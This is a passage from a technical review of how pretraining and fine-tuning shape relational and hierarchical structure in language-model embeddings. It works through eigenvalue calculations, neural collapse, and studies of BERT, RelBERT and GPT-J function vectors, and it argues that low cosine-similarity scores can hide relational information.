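By symmetry, *fish* gets −1.80. *Animal* is one link from both words, so their contributions to it cancel, as they do for the remaining words. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 1.80, so its eigenvalue is 1.80. The contrast between *flower* and *tree* has the same eigenvalue.

For plants against animals, let *plant* have the value p, and *flower* and *tree* the value q. The animal branch has −p and −q, and *organism* has 0. Applying M* gives

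- at *plant*: [f(0) − f(2)]p + 2[f(1) − f(3)]q = 1.801p + 1.047q
- at *flower*: [f(1) − f(3)]p + [f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)]q = 0.524p + 2.105q

We need both results to be the same multiple λ of the values we started with. That requires

λ² − 3.906λ + 3.242 = 0

which has the solutions 2.71 and 1.20. To check the larger one, set p = 1 and q = 0.867. The new value at *plant* is 1.801 + 0.908 = 2.71. At *flower* it is 0.524 + 1.825 = 2.35, which is 2.71 × 0.867, as it should be.

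The patterns by level have three unknowns: a for *organism*, b for *plant* and *animal*, and c for the four words at the bottom. The same procedure gives

- at *organism*: 1.967a + 1.144b + 0.666c
- at *plant*: 0.572a + 2.133b + 1.241c
- at *flower*: 0.166a + 0.620b + 2.162c

The eigenvalues are 3.47, 1.73 and 1.06. The largest goes with a = 1, b = 0.97 and c = 0.59, all positive, as the theorem requires. This is the full list for the tree:

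| Pattern | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| By level | 3.47, 1.73, 1.06 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71, 1.20 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |

The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal, 7 × 1.967 = 13.77, as they must. The four largest are 3.47 for level, 2.71 for plants against animals, and 1.80 twice for the finer splits, so a four-dimensional embedding would contain the whole branching structure. The next pattern by level is just below these, at 1.73. The general theorems don't determine its rank, which depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance.

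### Tests in word vectors and in Gemma

Real words are noisier than this. To test the theory, Nava and Wyart selected 11,735 nouns, leaving out ambiguous ones and any that Gemma 2B, a two-billion-parameter model, splits into several tokens. From these they drew trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 for each word that could serve as the root. For each tree, they measured how far the space spanned by the k leading patterns in the data overlapped with the space the theory predicts:

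g(k) = (1/k) × ‖UₖᵀVₖ‖²

The columns of Uₖ are the observed patterns, and those of Vₖ are the predicted patterns. The score is 1 for complete overlap and k/15 on average for random patterns. Comparing whole spaces is fairer than comparing single patterns, because patterns with equal eigenvalues can be combined into other, equally valid patterns.

The overlap was clearly higher than when Nava and Wyart shuffled which word had which vector. This was true of 2,048-dimensional word vectors and of Gemma's unembeddings, the output vectors the model uses to score each candidate next token. Only 21 words could serve as the root of a 15-word tree, so they repeated the analysis with 7-word trees, which had 144 possible roots. For most of those roots, the result held against a stricter control that shuffled the vectors only within each tree. It also held when they replaced the exponential with a different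 curve.

The Gemma result is more informative than the word-vector result because nobody built Gemma's vectors from M*. Nava and Wyart made the word vectors from the eigenvectors of M*, using the same Wikipedia counts to which they had fitted f(d), so that test mainly shows that the average trend is strong enough to persist despite the noise in individual pairs.

However, an unembedding is fixed for each token, so it is much more like a static word vector than like the contextual vectors in Gawin's study. When Nava and Wyart tested the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the match was still better than chance but much weaker. They used single words as prompts and did not search for the best layer, so choosing the prompts and layer more carefully might improve the match.

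### From word vectors to next-word prediction

A language model predicts a word from everything before it, so M* is not quite what it fits. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to explain why next-word prediction would produce similar geometry. In their account, a context settles some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is "king" or "queen". The model scores each word by the dot product of a context vector f(x) and a word vector g(y), which means that

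log [P(king | x) / P(queen | x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen))

Suppose that the odds of "king" over "queen" equal the odds of "man" over "woman" in every context that leaves gender open. Then g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same dot product with the vector for each of those contexts, so the two differences must agree in all directions those vectors span.

Real text rarely meets that condition, so Jiang and colleagues proposed another explanation, based on contexts that do settle the gender. If the ruler is clearly a woman, the model has to push the probability of "king" towards zero, which requires the relevant dot products to keep growing. They proved that in a simplified version of this task, gradient descent, the usual training method, gradually makes all the male-female differences point the same way. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between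 such differences was at least 0.97. The alignment was weaker in LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, but differences for the same concept were still more alike than those for separate concepts, which were almost at right angles.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, identified a matrix that plays the part of M* for next-word training. It has a row for each word and a column for each context. If n different words follow a context somewhere in the training text, and the vocabulary has V words, the entry is

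- 1 − n/V for a word that follows the context at least once
- −n/V for a word that never does

With a vocabulary of 1,000 and a context that has ten possible next words, the matrix entry is 0.99 for each word that can follow the context and −0.01 for every other word. After long training, the vectors for words and contexts approximately factor this matrix, much as word2vec's vectors factor M*. But M* depends on how often words occur together, while this matrix records only whether a word ever follows a context.

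The leading dimensions again run from coarse distinctions to fine ones. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a two-layer transformer on sentences about organisms and their properties. The model separated animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data, and learned finer groups, such as animals that live in water, between the 40th and the 200th. A simplified version of the theory predicts this order, because the time needed to learn a dimension is inversely proportional to its strength.

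On real text, however, single dimensions usually had no clear meaning, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis had to combine five to seven of them to find recognizable groups. In small samples of children's stories and Wikipedia, these groups were mostly grammatical, such as past-tense verbs, while GPT-2 had a wider range of meaningful groups. The theory also assumes that vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions for about 256,000 tokens, so the proof doesn't cover models like it.

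### Two explanations of the same hierarchy

Before Nava and Wyart, Kiho Park and others found hierarchies in the unembeddings of language models and explained them by how the models use these vectors. If a model can change *bird* to *fish* while keeping the concept *animal* fixed, the vector for *bird* should be the vector for *animal* plus a refinement at right angles to it. They found roughly this. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) point out that the method works only for concepts that are a single token, so it can't handle Babe Ruth as a kind of baseball player.

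Nava and Wyart ran the same test on artificial vectors computed from f(d) alone, without a language model. The refinements were again nearly at right angles. The seven-word tree shows how this can happen. To simplify Park's method, we define a concept's vector as the average of the vectors for its word and all the words below it. The cosine between the *animal* vector and the step from *animal* to *bird* is then −0.04, almost a right angle. If we wrongly make *plant* the parent of *bird*, the corresponding cosine is −0.56.

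Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful to a model, but that its usefulness is not why it exists. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern. Finding the pattern in a model therefore does not prove that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies, though it could still have one that uses the geometry that co-occurrence produces.

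### Arranging words is not grouping pairs

These results make it hard to argue that co-occurrence leaves a model with only disorganized traces of meaning. But they concern where words lie relative to one another, whereas Gawin asked whether *pairs* of words group by relation. An entry in M* measures how strongly two words are associated, not how they are related. Wheel and car could have the same entry as stove and cooking, even though a wheel is part of a car and a stove is used for cooking.

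The organism tree shows that embeddings can arrange words perfectly by kind without giving similar vectors to pairs that share a relation. Both (bird, animal) and (flower, plant) are kind-of pairs, yet the vector from *bird* to *animal* has a cosine of only 0.03 with the vector from *flower* to *plant*. Concatenating the two word vectors in each pair doesn't help. The pair (bird, animal) then has a cosine of 0.05 with (flower, plant) but 0.19 with (fish, bird), which is not a kind-of pair.

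Pairs of consecutive months would not cluster by their differences either. "Next month" is always a turn of 30° on the circle, but the step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August.

Analogies are the exception, because text statistics alone do group these word pairs by relation in the model of Korchinski and colleagues. In that model, queen − king equals woman − man exactly, so all pairs that differ only in gender share one difference vector. The grouping appears only after subtracting one word's vector from the other's, and only if the relation changes a single independent attribute. None of the three papers derives a comparable result for part-whole or functional relations, which are two of Gawin's three classes.

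## The case that pretraining supplies the structure and supervision makes it explicit

A middle position between the supervision and statistical accounts is that a pretrained model already distinguishes relations, but the differences are small compared with everything else in its vectors, and supervision enlarges them. This could explain why Gawin found clusters by relation in BERT only after fine-tuning.

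A small example shows how this could work. Suppose the vector for a word pair has a topic part of length 10 and, at right angles to it, a relation part of length 1. Suppose also that different topics lie at right angles to each other, and so do different relations. Multiplying the relation part by 30 then changes the cosines as follows:

| Two pairs | What they share | Cosine before | Cosine after |
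|---|---|---|---|
| (wheel, car) and (finger, hand) | relation | 1/101 = 0.01 | 900/1000 = 0.90 |
| (wheel, car) and (car, driving) | topic | 100/101 = 0.99 | 100/1000 = 0.10 |

The pairs cluster by topic before the multiplication and by relation afterwards. The multiplication adds no information, and a probe could identify the relation before or after it.

If supervision only enlarges distinctions that pretraining has already created, a few labelled examples should be enough, and pretrained models should do much better than models with random weights. Relations missing from the labelled data should also benefit, and much of the model could remain unchanged. If supervision had to build relational structure from nothing, it would probably need many examples, and pretraining would give little advantage. The middle position differs less from the statistical account, because both trace the structure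 to pretraining. But the statistical theories describe geometry that is visible without labels, while the middle position allows for relations that don't show up in ordinary distances.

### Why training on labels produces clusters

Training a classifier tends to produce clusters whatever the classes are, which weakens Gawin's main evidence for the supervision view.

The output layer of a classifier has a weight vector wₖ for each class k. It scores a pair's vector h by the dot product wₖ · h and turns the scores into probabilities pₖ. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p for the correct class c. Moving h in this direction reduces the loss fastest:

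w_c − Σ pₖwₖ = Σ pₖ(w_c − wₖ)

Suppose the model gives a part-whole pair a probability of 0.8 for part-whole, 0.15 for kind-of and 0.05 for functional. The direction is then

0.15 (w_part − w_kind) + 0.05 (w_part − w_func)

So training pushes the pair towards the part-whole weights and away from the other two, especially those of the class the model is most likely to confuse it with. Training pulls every part-whole pair towards the same weights, which draws these pairs together. The weights also move towards the pairs in their class. Since the probability of the correct class never quite reaches 1, the pull continues even after the model labels every training pair correctly.

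*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) gave the end state of this process its name. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists its four properties, which concern the last layer:

- The vectors in each class shrink to their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall average, become equally long and as far apart in angle as possible.
- The output weights line up with the class means.
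- The classifier in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean.

With C classes, the cosine between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1). For Gawin's three classes, that is −0.5, an angle of 120°. If embeddings are measured from the overall average, two pairs with the same relation would have a cosine distance of 0, and two pairs with different relations would have a distance of 1.5. Gawin's similarity score is higher when embeddings follow this pattern.

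Full collapse requires training well past the point of zero errors, and the number of classes can't exceed the number of dimensions plus one. BERT easily meets the second condition, with 768 dimensions for three classes. Fine-tuning normally stops too early to meet the first, but *Neural Collapse* (2022) describes the collapse as the extreme form of a more general shrinking process, so a shorter training run should produce looser clusters of the same kind.

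### A control for Gawin's result

The loss doesn't depend on what the labels mean. If they marked whether the first word of a pair was longer than, shorter than or the same length as the second, the same loss would pull the pairs into three clusters, provided BERT could learn the rule. Clusters alone therefore don't show that a model has acquired an abstract relation.

Gawin's study needs a control that fine-tunes BERT on learnable groupings that have nothing to do with relations. One could sort the same 3,600 pairs into three equal classes by word length or topic, fine-tune a fresh copy of BERT on about 2,500 of them, and compute the similarity score on the rest. Gawin's shuffled-label control doesn't do this, because it retrained only the probe and used labels with no rule to learn.

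Held-back pairs are important because a network can memorize even random labels, so its training pairs could cluster even if it had learned nothing general. Fine-tuning can also arrange training and test examples differently. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) measured the distances between labels separately in the training and test data. In one small version of BERT, the correlation between the two sets of distances fell from 0.82 to 0.44 after fine-tuning.

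If BERT clustered held-back pairs by topic about as well as by relation, Gawin's score of 0.77 would show only that BERT can learn to sort pairs into three classes. If BERT needed far fewer examples to learn relations than to learn equally simple arbitrary groupings, that would suggest pretraining had prepared it for relations in particular. The training and test pairs would also have to share no words, or BERT could still rely on single-word shortcuts.

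Zhou and Srikumar made a related comparison using prepositions. They fine-tuned separate copies of BERT on 40 labels for a preposition's function in its sentence, on a closely related set of labels, and on parts of speech. The part-of-speech task puts all prepositions in one class, so it works against distinguishing their functions. They measured the distance from each of the 40 labels to the nearest other label before and after fine-tuning, then trained a probe to recover the function.

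| Fine-tuned on | Labels that moved apart | Labels that moved closer | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 87.8% |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | 89.6% |
| Related preposition labels | 27 | 13 | 88.5% |
| Parts of speech | 0 | 40 | 83.2% |

The geometry of the embeddings changed to match whichever labels the training used. The probe's accuracy changed much less, and after part-of-speech training the probe could still recover most of the preposition functions. That fits the idea that fine-tuning mainly changes how prominent a distinction is in the embeddings.

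In a very small BERT model with two layers, fine-tuning likewise changed the geometry much more than a probe's accuracy. Zhou and Srikumar divided labelled points into non-overlapping clusters, each containing a single label. Separating the parts of speech took 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards, but the probe's accuracy rose only from 90.8% to 91.7%.

In the standard BERT model, a linear boundary could already separate the labels in four of the five tasks studied. Fine-tuning still pushed the labels further apart, but it largely preserved their layout. Even in the higher layers, the distances between labels before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of more than 0.5. There would be little reason to expect this correlation if supervision had built a new arrangement from scratch. But these labels are mostly grammatical, and part-whole and functional pairs may not behave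 the same way.

### What survives fine-tuning

In an earlier study, *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) examined how training BERT on other tasks affects its relational information. They trained copies of BERT on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and identifying the grammatical links in a sentence. One of their probes classified the relation between two nouns in a sentence. It scored an F1 of 79.5 on pretrained BERT and only 39.0 on a BERT with random weights, the widest such gap among their eight probes. On the context-free vectors that enter BERT's first layer, it scored 58.8.

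About half of the probe's score therefore depended on pretraining. Fine-tuning lowered the score by 0.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the task. None of the three tasks used labels for semantic relations, so the study shows that relational information survives training on other tasks, but not how training on relations would affect it.

Later papers usually cite Merchant and colleagues for a different finding, that fine-tuning mainly changes the top layers. They also used representational similarity analysis, comparing the distances among 5,000 tokens before and after fine-tuning. In the model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 to the original. The model fine-tuned for question answering stayed close to the original up to layer 7.

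Grammatical parsing was the exception, with changes starting at layer 4 or 5. Zhou and Srikumar omit it from their summary of the finding, but it may be the most relevant case here because parsing, like relation classification, labels links between two words. In Gawin's fine-tuned model, clustering by relation also begins to rise steeply at layer 5. The middle position allows for changes that deep, but the larger changes in the top layers do little to support it. As Merchant and colleagues point out, training signals tend to weaken on their way down from the output, so the top layers might change most whatever the model was learning.

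The amount of fine-tuning data also affects how much word-order information a probe can recover. In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) fine-tuned BERT to recognize questions with the same meaning, then tested whether a probe could tell if two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. At the top layer, the probe's accuracy was 83% before fine-tuning and 54% after training on all 364,000 question pairs, where guessing would score 50%. After training on 2,500 pairs, accuracy was less than two points below the original 83%.

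Most of this difference disappeared when Mehrafarin and colleagues trained on smaller sets for as many steps as on the full data. The number of updates therefore mattered more than the variety of examples. Gawin also used about 2,500 training pairs, so fine-tuning probably left much of BERT's other information intact, though the tasks are too different to be sure.

Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, came closer to measuring how much useful structure ordinary distances can hide. They studied isotropy, which is how evenly vectors spread out in all directions. BERT's vectors spread unevenly, and a few directions account for much of their variation. Rajaee and Pilehvar compared BERT's similarity scores for pairs of sentences with human ratings, before and after removing these dominant directions. To remove them, they grouped the vectors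 into clusters, centred each cluster and deleted the 12 directions along which its vectors varied most. Agreement with the human ratings is given as a rank correlation multiplied by 100.

| Model | All directions | Dominant directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, pretrained | 54.1 | 74.0 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| RoBERTa, pretrained | 34.0 | 73.9 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.1 | 61.0 |

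In pretrained BERT, removing the dominant directions achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that fine-tuning did. The figure was about 85% in RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on more text. The removal used no similarity ratings, so pretraining must have supplied that much of the structure. After fine-tuning, the dominant directions carried information the task needed, and removing them made the scores worse.

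This is close to what the middle position predicts, although Rajaee and Pilehvar leave open whether fine-tuning added the information in those directions or made explicit what BERT already encoded. They also tested sentence similarity instead of relations, so the proportions don't apply to word pairs.

### RelBERT and relations missing from the training data

RelBERT gives more direct evidence about relations. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) introduced the first version of the model, and *RelBERT* (2023) extended the work. The method puts a word pair into a sentence in which the writer claims to have discovered the relation between the two words. It then averages the model's output vectors over the sentence and fine-tunes the model so that these averages reflect the relation.

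The training data cover 79 narrow relations in ten broad categories, such as part-whole, contrast and cause-purpose. For each narrow relation, the method takes the ten most typical pairs as positive examples and the ten least typical as negative ones, and sets aside a fifth of the pairs for validation. The main loss in the later version is

loss = −log [exp(cos(a, b)/τ) / (exp(cos(a, b)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(a, n)/τ))]

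Here a and b are the vectors of two pairs with the same relation, and the sum runs over pairs n with other relations. The constant τ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in cosine. The loss falls as a moves closer to b and away from the others, so training directly encourages pairs with the same relation to cluster. Clustering among the training relations is therefore expected, and the informative tests are those on new questions and new relations.

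RelBERT answers an analogy question by choosing the candidate pair whose vector has the highest cosine with the given pair's vector. On 374 questions, mostly from the SAT (a US college admission test), the larger RelBERT scored 73%. GPT-3, a far bigger model, had scored 54% without examples, and a 2005 method based on counting the phrases that link two words had scored 56%. GPT-4 later scored 80% with one wording of the question but only 62.5% with another.

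Untuned RoBERTa, the model underneath RelBERT, scored 41%. This comparison is not quite fair, because the untuned model's answers were selected by which made the most probable sentence instead of by comparing vectors. But the 2021 paper also reports that optimizing only the prompt, with RoBERTa's weights fixed, gave much worse results than fine-tuning, so supervision clearly did something that a better prompt couldn't.

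Pretraining made a large difference as well. *RelBERT* reports the same fine-tuning on three pretrained models of the same class, with these average scores on nine sets of analogy questions:

| Model | After fine-tuning on the same pairs |
|---|---|
| ALBERT | 39.7% |
| BERT | 45.0% |
| RoBERTa | 59.0% |

The labels were identical, so the 14-point gap between BERT and RoBERTa comes mainly from differences between the models before they were trained on those labels. Some of the gap may be chance, since three runs with RoBERTa averaged 55.5%. All three models had some pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how well a network without pretraining would do with the same labels.

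More labels didn't necessarily help either. Fine-tuning on ConceptNet, the database Gawin used, gave RelBERT an average of more than 20,000 examples for each of 28 relations. On analogy questions made from ConceptNet itself, this version scored 22.7%, compared with 39.8% for the version fine-tuned on only about 15 examples per relation from the other dataset. If supervision supplied the knowledge, one would expect the version with more examples to score higher. The smaller dataset was better chosen, with finer distinctions and the most typical pairs of each relation.

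Both papers also left relations out of the training data. When the 2021 paper omitted the kind-of category, the F1 score for kind-of pairs changed by between −1.5 and +5.0 points across five test sets. The later paper left out part-whole relations, and the score for part-whole pairs rose on three of four test sets and fell by about four points on the other. The largest drop was almost eight points, on one test set, when the model was trained without opposites.

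These results are weaker evidence of transfer than they look, because each test trained a small neural network on labelled examples of the relation left out of RelBERT's training. They show that the relation could still be decoded, but this was also true of ordinary word vectors. The analogy questions are a better test of transfer because they need no further training. One set covers facts about people and organizations, such as which party a politician belonged to, and RelBERT's training data contained no such names. The smaller RelBERT scored 66.7% on this set, while untuned RoBERTa of the same size scored 14.8%. Other runs of the same method scored as low as 46.4%, which is still a large improvement over untuned RoBERTa.

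RelBERT can't have learned those facts from its training pairs. According to the 2021 paper, most of the knowledge in RelBERT's vectors comes from pretraining, and the transfer results support this. Supervision taught the model to produce vectors in which relations outweigh topics, and this carried over to relations it wasn't trained on.

### Tuning a single vector in a frozen model

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights makes it hard to separate what the model learned in pretraining from what it learned in fine-tuning. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026) avoided this problem in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors* by freezing the whole model and training one vector for each relation. They started from function vectors, which combine the outputs of a few attention heads that help the model carry out a relation. Adding the vector for "opposite" to the model's internal state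 should make it answer "rich" with "poor".

To tune a vector, they add it at layer 12, give the model the first word of a pair and compare its prediction with the second word. They then adjust the vector to reduce

loss = cross-entropy + λ‖v‖

The second term keeps the vector v from growing too large. Only v changes, so GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, keeps the weights it had after pretraining.

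Kang and colleagues say that about 20 labelled pairs can be enough for tuning. They used ten pairs for each of the 79 narrow relations in the collection used to train RelBERT, and between 18 and 987 pairs per relation in their larger datasets. Finding the original vectors also required labelled pairs, 70% of the data for each relation in the larger datasets, but involved no training.

The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on new pairs when the prompt contains no examples. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it is among the model's five most likely words.

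| | Six selected relations | All 15 simple relations | 79 narrow relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 5.1% | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| Original vector | 42.3% | 54.1% | 30.2% |
| Tuned vector | 75.2% | 87.2% | 60.8% |

The scores in the first row are a poor measure of what GPT-J has learned, because the word "rich" alone doesn't specify whether the output should be an opposite, a synonym or a French translation. The original vector supplies that instruction, using activity that the pretrained model already produces when given examples. This accounts for 37 of the 70 points gained on the six relations.

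Tuning adds the other 33 points. That gain required supervision, but it also depends on pretraining, because the same vector is used for every question about a relation and can't contain a separate answer for each new word. The vector for capitals can make city names more likely, but the frozen weights have to connect Chile with Santiago. GPT-J does about as well with ten examples in the prompt and no vector, so the tuned vector doesn't appear to take it far beyond what pretraining had made possible.

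Kang and colleagues also tried starting from a random vector. This did worse than starting from the original function vector, and the larger models needed more training to bring the random start close to the original's performance. The result supports the idea that the model already has a useful representation of the relation for supervision to refine. It does not test pretraining as a whole, because the random vector still went into a pretrained model.

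### Agreement with human judgments

The same study compared distances inside GPT-J with people's judgments of which word pairs have similar relations. People rate black-white as more like happy-sad than like happy-joyful, for instance. Kang and colleagues put each pair into an unfinished analogy and recorded the output of the attention heads one layer after the point where they insert the vectors. These are the correlations with the human judgments in two experiments, which used different pairs and relations:

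| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Original vector | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Tuned vector | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The first row is the clearest evidence for pretraining. GPT-J's distances agreed moderately well with human judgments even without an added vector, whereas Gawin found almost no relational clustering in pretrained BERT. The two studies differ in the model, the prompt and the part of the network they measured, any of which could explain the different results.

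In the first experiment, the original vector already produced nearly all of the later gain. In the second, tuning contributed about three-quarters of the gain, but for LLaMA-2 the tuned vector raised the correlation only from 0.73, the untouched model's score, to 0.75. The method itself may account for part of the gains in both experiments. If each pair received the vector for its own relation, as the procedure seems to imply, then pairs with the same relation received the same vector, which would make them more alike regardless of what the model had learned.

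### Combining vectors for new relations

Finally, Kang and colleagues combined the tuned vectors to handle analogies whose relation nobody had labelled. Given "nose is to scent as antenna is to what?", they tested how well each of 118 relation vectors helped the model get from "nose" to "scent". They used the results to weight the vectors, added the weighted vectors together and inserted the sum when asking about "antenna". They also trained a correction to the weights on 2,430 analogy problems.

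| GPT-J, correct answer among its top five | 40 analogies between distant subjects | 374 SAT analogies |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 42.5% | 33.4% |
| Combined original vectors | 50.5% | 36.7% |
| Combined tuned vectors | 61.0% | 49.1% |

On easier analogies within one subject, the combined tuned vectors made little difference to GPT-J and slightly lowered the scores of two LLaMA models. Kang and colleagues suggest that models can solve these analogies by association, without working out the relation. The gain on the distant analogies is only seven or eight questions, so the SAT result is more reliable. On the SAT questions, about four-fifths of the improvement came from using tuned vectors instead of the original ones, so supervision accounted for a larger share of the improvement than in the simple word-completion test.

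## What a low similarity score does and does not show

A similarity score can be low even when the vectors contain relational structure. Gawin obtained a similarity score of 0.04 and a probe accuracy of 79% from the same pretrained BERT vectors, and took the low score as a sign that relational structure was missing. A linear probe can give almost no weight to most of the 768 numbers in a vector, but cosine similarity depends mainly on the numbers that vary most, whether or not they have anything to do with relations.

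### How high the score can go

The calculations in this subsection and the next are this report's own. They begin with the maximum possible score, which is below 1.

The Spearman correlation works on ranks, so we first put all the distances in order and spread their ranks evenly from 0 to 1. Let p be the share of comparisons in which both word pairs have the same relation. With three equal classes, p is 1/3. In a perfect arrangement, these comparisons fill the lowest third of the ranks, with an average of 1/6. The others average 2/3, so the gap between the averages is 1/2. For a list with only two values, the correlation is

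ρ = gap × √(p(1 − p)) / standard deviation of the ranks

Evenly spread ranks have a standard deviation of 1/√12, which gives

ρ = ½ × √(1/3 × 2/3) × √12 = √(3 × 1/3 × 2/3) = 0.82

Gawin's score of 0.77 after fine-tuning is therefore about 94% of the maximum. For imperfect arrangements the same reasoning gives

ρ = 0.82 × (2A − 1)

where A is the chance that a randomly chosen same-relation comparison has a smaller distance than a randomly chosen different-relation one. A score of 0.04 means that A is about 52%, and a score of 0.77 means that it is about 97%.

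The low score shows that the vectors Gawin measured had no tight clusters the size of the groups defined by ConceptNet's nine narrower labels. If pretrained BERT had grouped the pairs tightly by those labels, with the nine groups scattered at random, a third of the same-class comparisons would have fallen inside a group and the score would have been about 0.27. The score could miss much smaller clusters, since tight groups of ten pairs each would add less than 0.01. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that one score over all comparisons can't separate local neighbourhoods from broad organization, and proposes a version of the analysis that compares different scales.

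The formula also gives some evidence about whether Gawin's score of 0.77 includes the training pairs, which is not stated in the paper. The fine-tuned model misclassified one in ten held-back pairs. If those pairs lay well inside the wrong clusters, the held-back pairs alone would score about 0.59. Including the training pairs would raise the score to about 0.74, assuming the model had fitted all of them. The reported score is closer to 0.74, but it could still come from held-back pairs alone if most of the errors lay near the borders between clusters.

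### A relation hidden in 768 dimensions

The same vectors can give a probe accuracy of 79% and a similarity score of 0.04, even when they represent the relations in a very orderly way. Suppose that each pair's vector is its class mean plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 768 dimensions, and that the three class means form an equilateral triangle around the origin. Every part-whole pair then has the same relational component.

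1. An ideal probe assigns each vector to the nearest class mean. It makes an error when the noise carries a vector more than half the length of a side towards one of the other means. To be right 79% of the time, it needs sides of length 2.27, which puts each mean 1.31 from the origin. Noise outside the triangle's plane makes no difference to it.
2. Two vectors from the same class have an average dot product of 1.31² = 1.72. For different classes the means are 120° apart, so the average is 1.72 × (−½) = −0.86. The gap is 2.58.
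3. Noise makes the individual dot products vary widely around these averages. It contributes 768 random products, each with a variance of 1, so the standard deviation is about √768 = 27.7. The class means raise it slightly, to 27.8.
4. All the vectors have nearly the same length, so the cosine ranks comparisons almost as the dot product does. The gap is only 2.58/27.8 = 0.093 standard deviations. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, A = Φ(0.093/√2) = 0.526.
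5. The expected score is 0.82 × (2 × 0.526 − 1) = 0.04.

In this example the relation accounts for about 0.2% of the variance in the vectors. The probe finds the plane that contains the relation, while the cosine also includes noise from the other 766 dimensions. With only 50 dimensions, the ideal probe would still be right 79% of the time, but the similarity score would rise to about 0.16. The score therefore depends heavily on how much unrelated variation the vectors contain.

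A real probe has to estimate the right directions from about 2,500 examples, so the means would have to be somewhat further apart for it to reach 79%. By a rough estimate, that would raise the expected similarity score to between 0.05 and 0.07. Real BERT vectors are also noisier in some directions than in others, so the close match with Gawin's 0.04 is no evidence that they resemble the vectors in the example. The match shows only that the score can be this low both when a relation is missing and when it is consistent but faint. The two cases can't be told apart from the UMAP plots either, because in the example a vector's nearest neighbours would mostly reflect noise.

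### When a few dimensions decide the cosine

In real models, a handful of dimensions can drown out the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into the contribution of each dimension:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖)

They did this for 500,000 randomly chosen pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. At layer 11 of BERT, one dimension out of 768 accounted for 88% of the average cosine. Such a dimension can be harmless if its value is large but nearly the same for every token, because it then raises all the cosines without much affecting which tokens are closest. To test this, they removed the dimension and measured how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. The new cosines explained only 5% of the variation in the old ones at layer 11 and 21% at layer 12, compared with 99.8% in word2vec. The cosine is therefore a much safer guide to static vectors than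 to BERT's upper layers.

In the later layers of four transformers, one to five dimensions drove the differences in cosine similarity. These dimensions were often unimportant to the model's predictions. Setting them to zero hardly changed which words GPT-2 predicted, though the gap between their effect on cosine similarity and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT's last layer.

The dominant dimensions are often sensitive to full stops and to the first position in the input. Gawin took every vector from the first position because BERT's start marker is there. BERT's dominant dimension would do little harm to the ranking if it has about the same value for every start marker, but it could hide the relations if it varies with something like phrase length. Timkey and van Schijndel studied ordinary tokens in running text, so their figures are evidence of the risk but don't measure its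 effect on Gawin's score.

They also found that subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation brought the cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer, with BERT's early layers as the main exception. This correction also removed most of the apparent decline in the upper layers. Gawin could rerun the similarity analysis this way without training anything. A score that stayed low would still be ambiguous, because the dimensions in the worked example are already equal and the correction would leave its score at 0.04.

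### Features a network uses but barely shows

A feature can account for little of the variance in a network's vectors even when the network depends on it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly and got them right on new lists.

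Just before the output, the easy feature explained more than half of the variance in the vectors, and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the two directions with the most variance showed two clusters, separated entirely by the easy feature. Anyone relying on the plot would have concluded that the network ignored the hard feature.

Similarity analysis was misleading in the same way. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared networks trained to compute both an easy and a hard feature with networks trained to compute only one. The networks trained on both looked very similar to those trained on only the easy feature and very different from those trained on only the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard task didn't look especially similar to each other.

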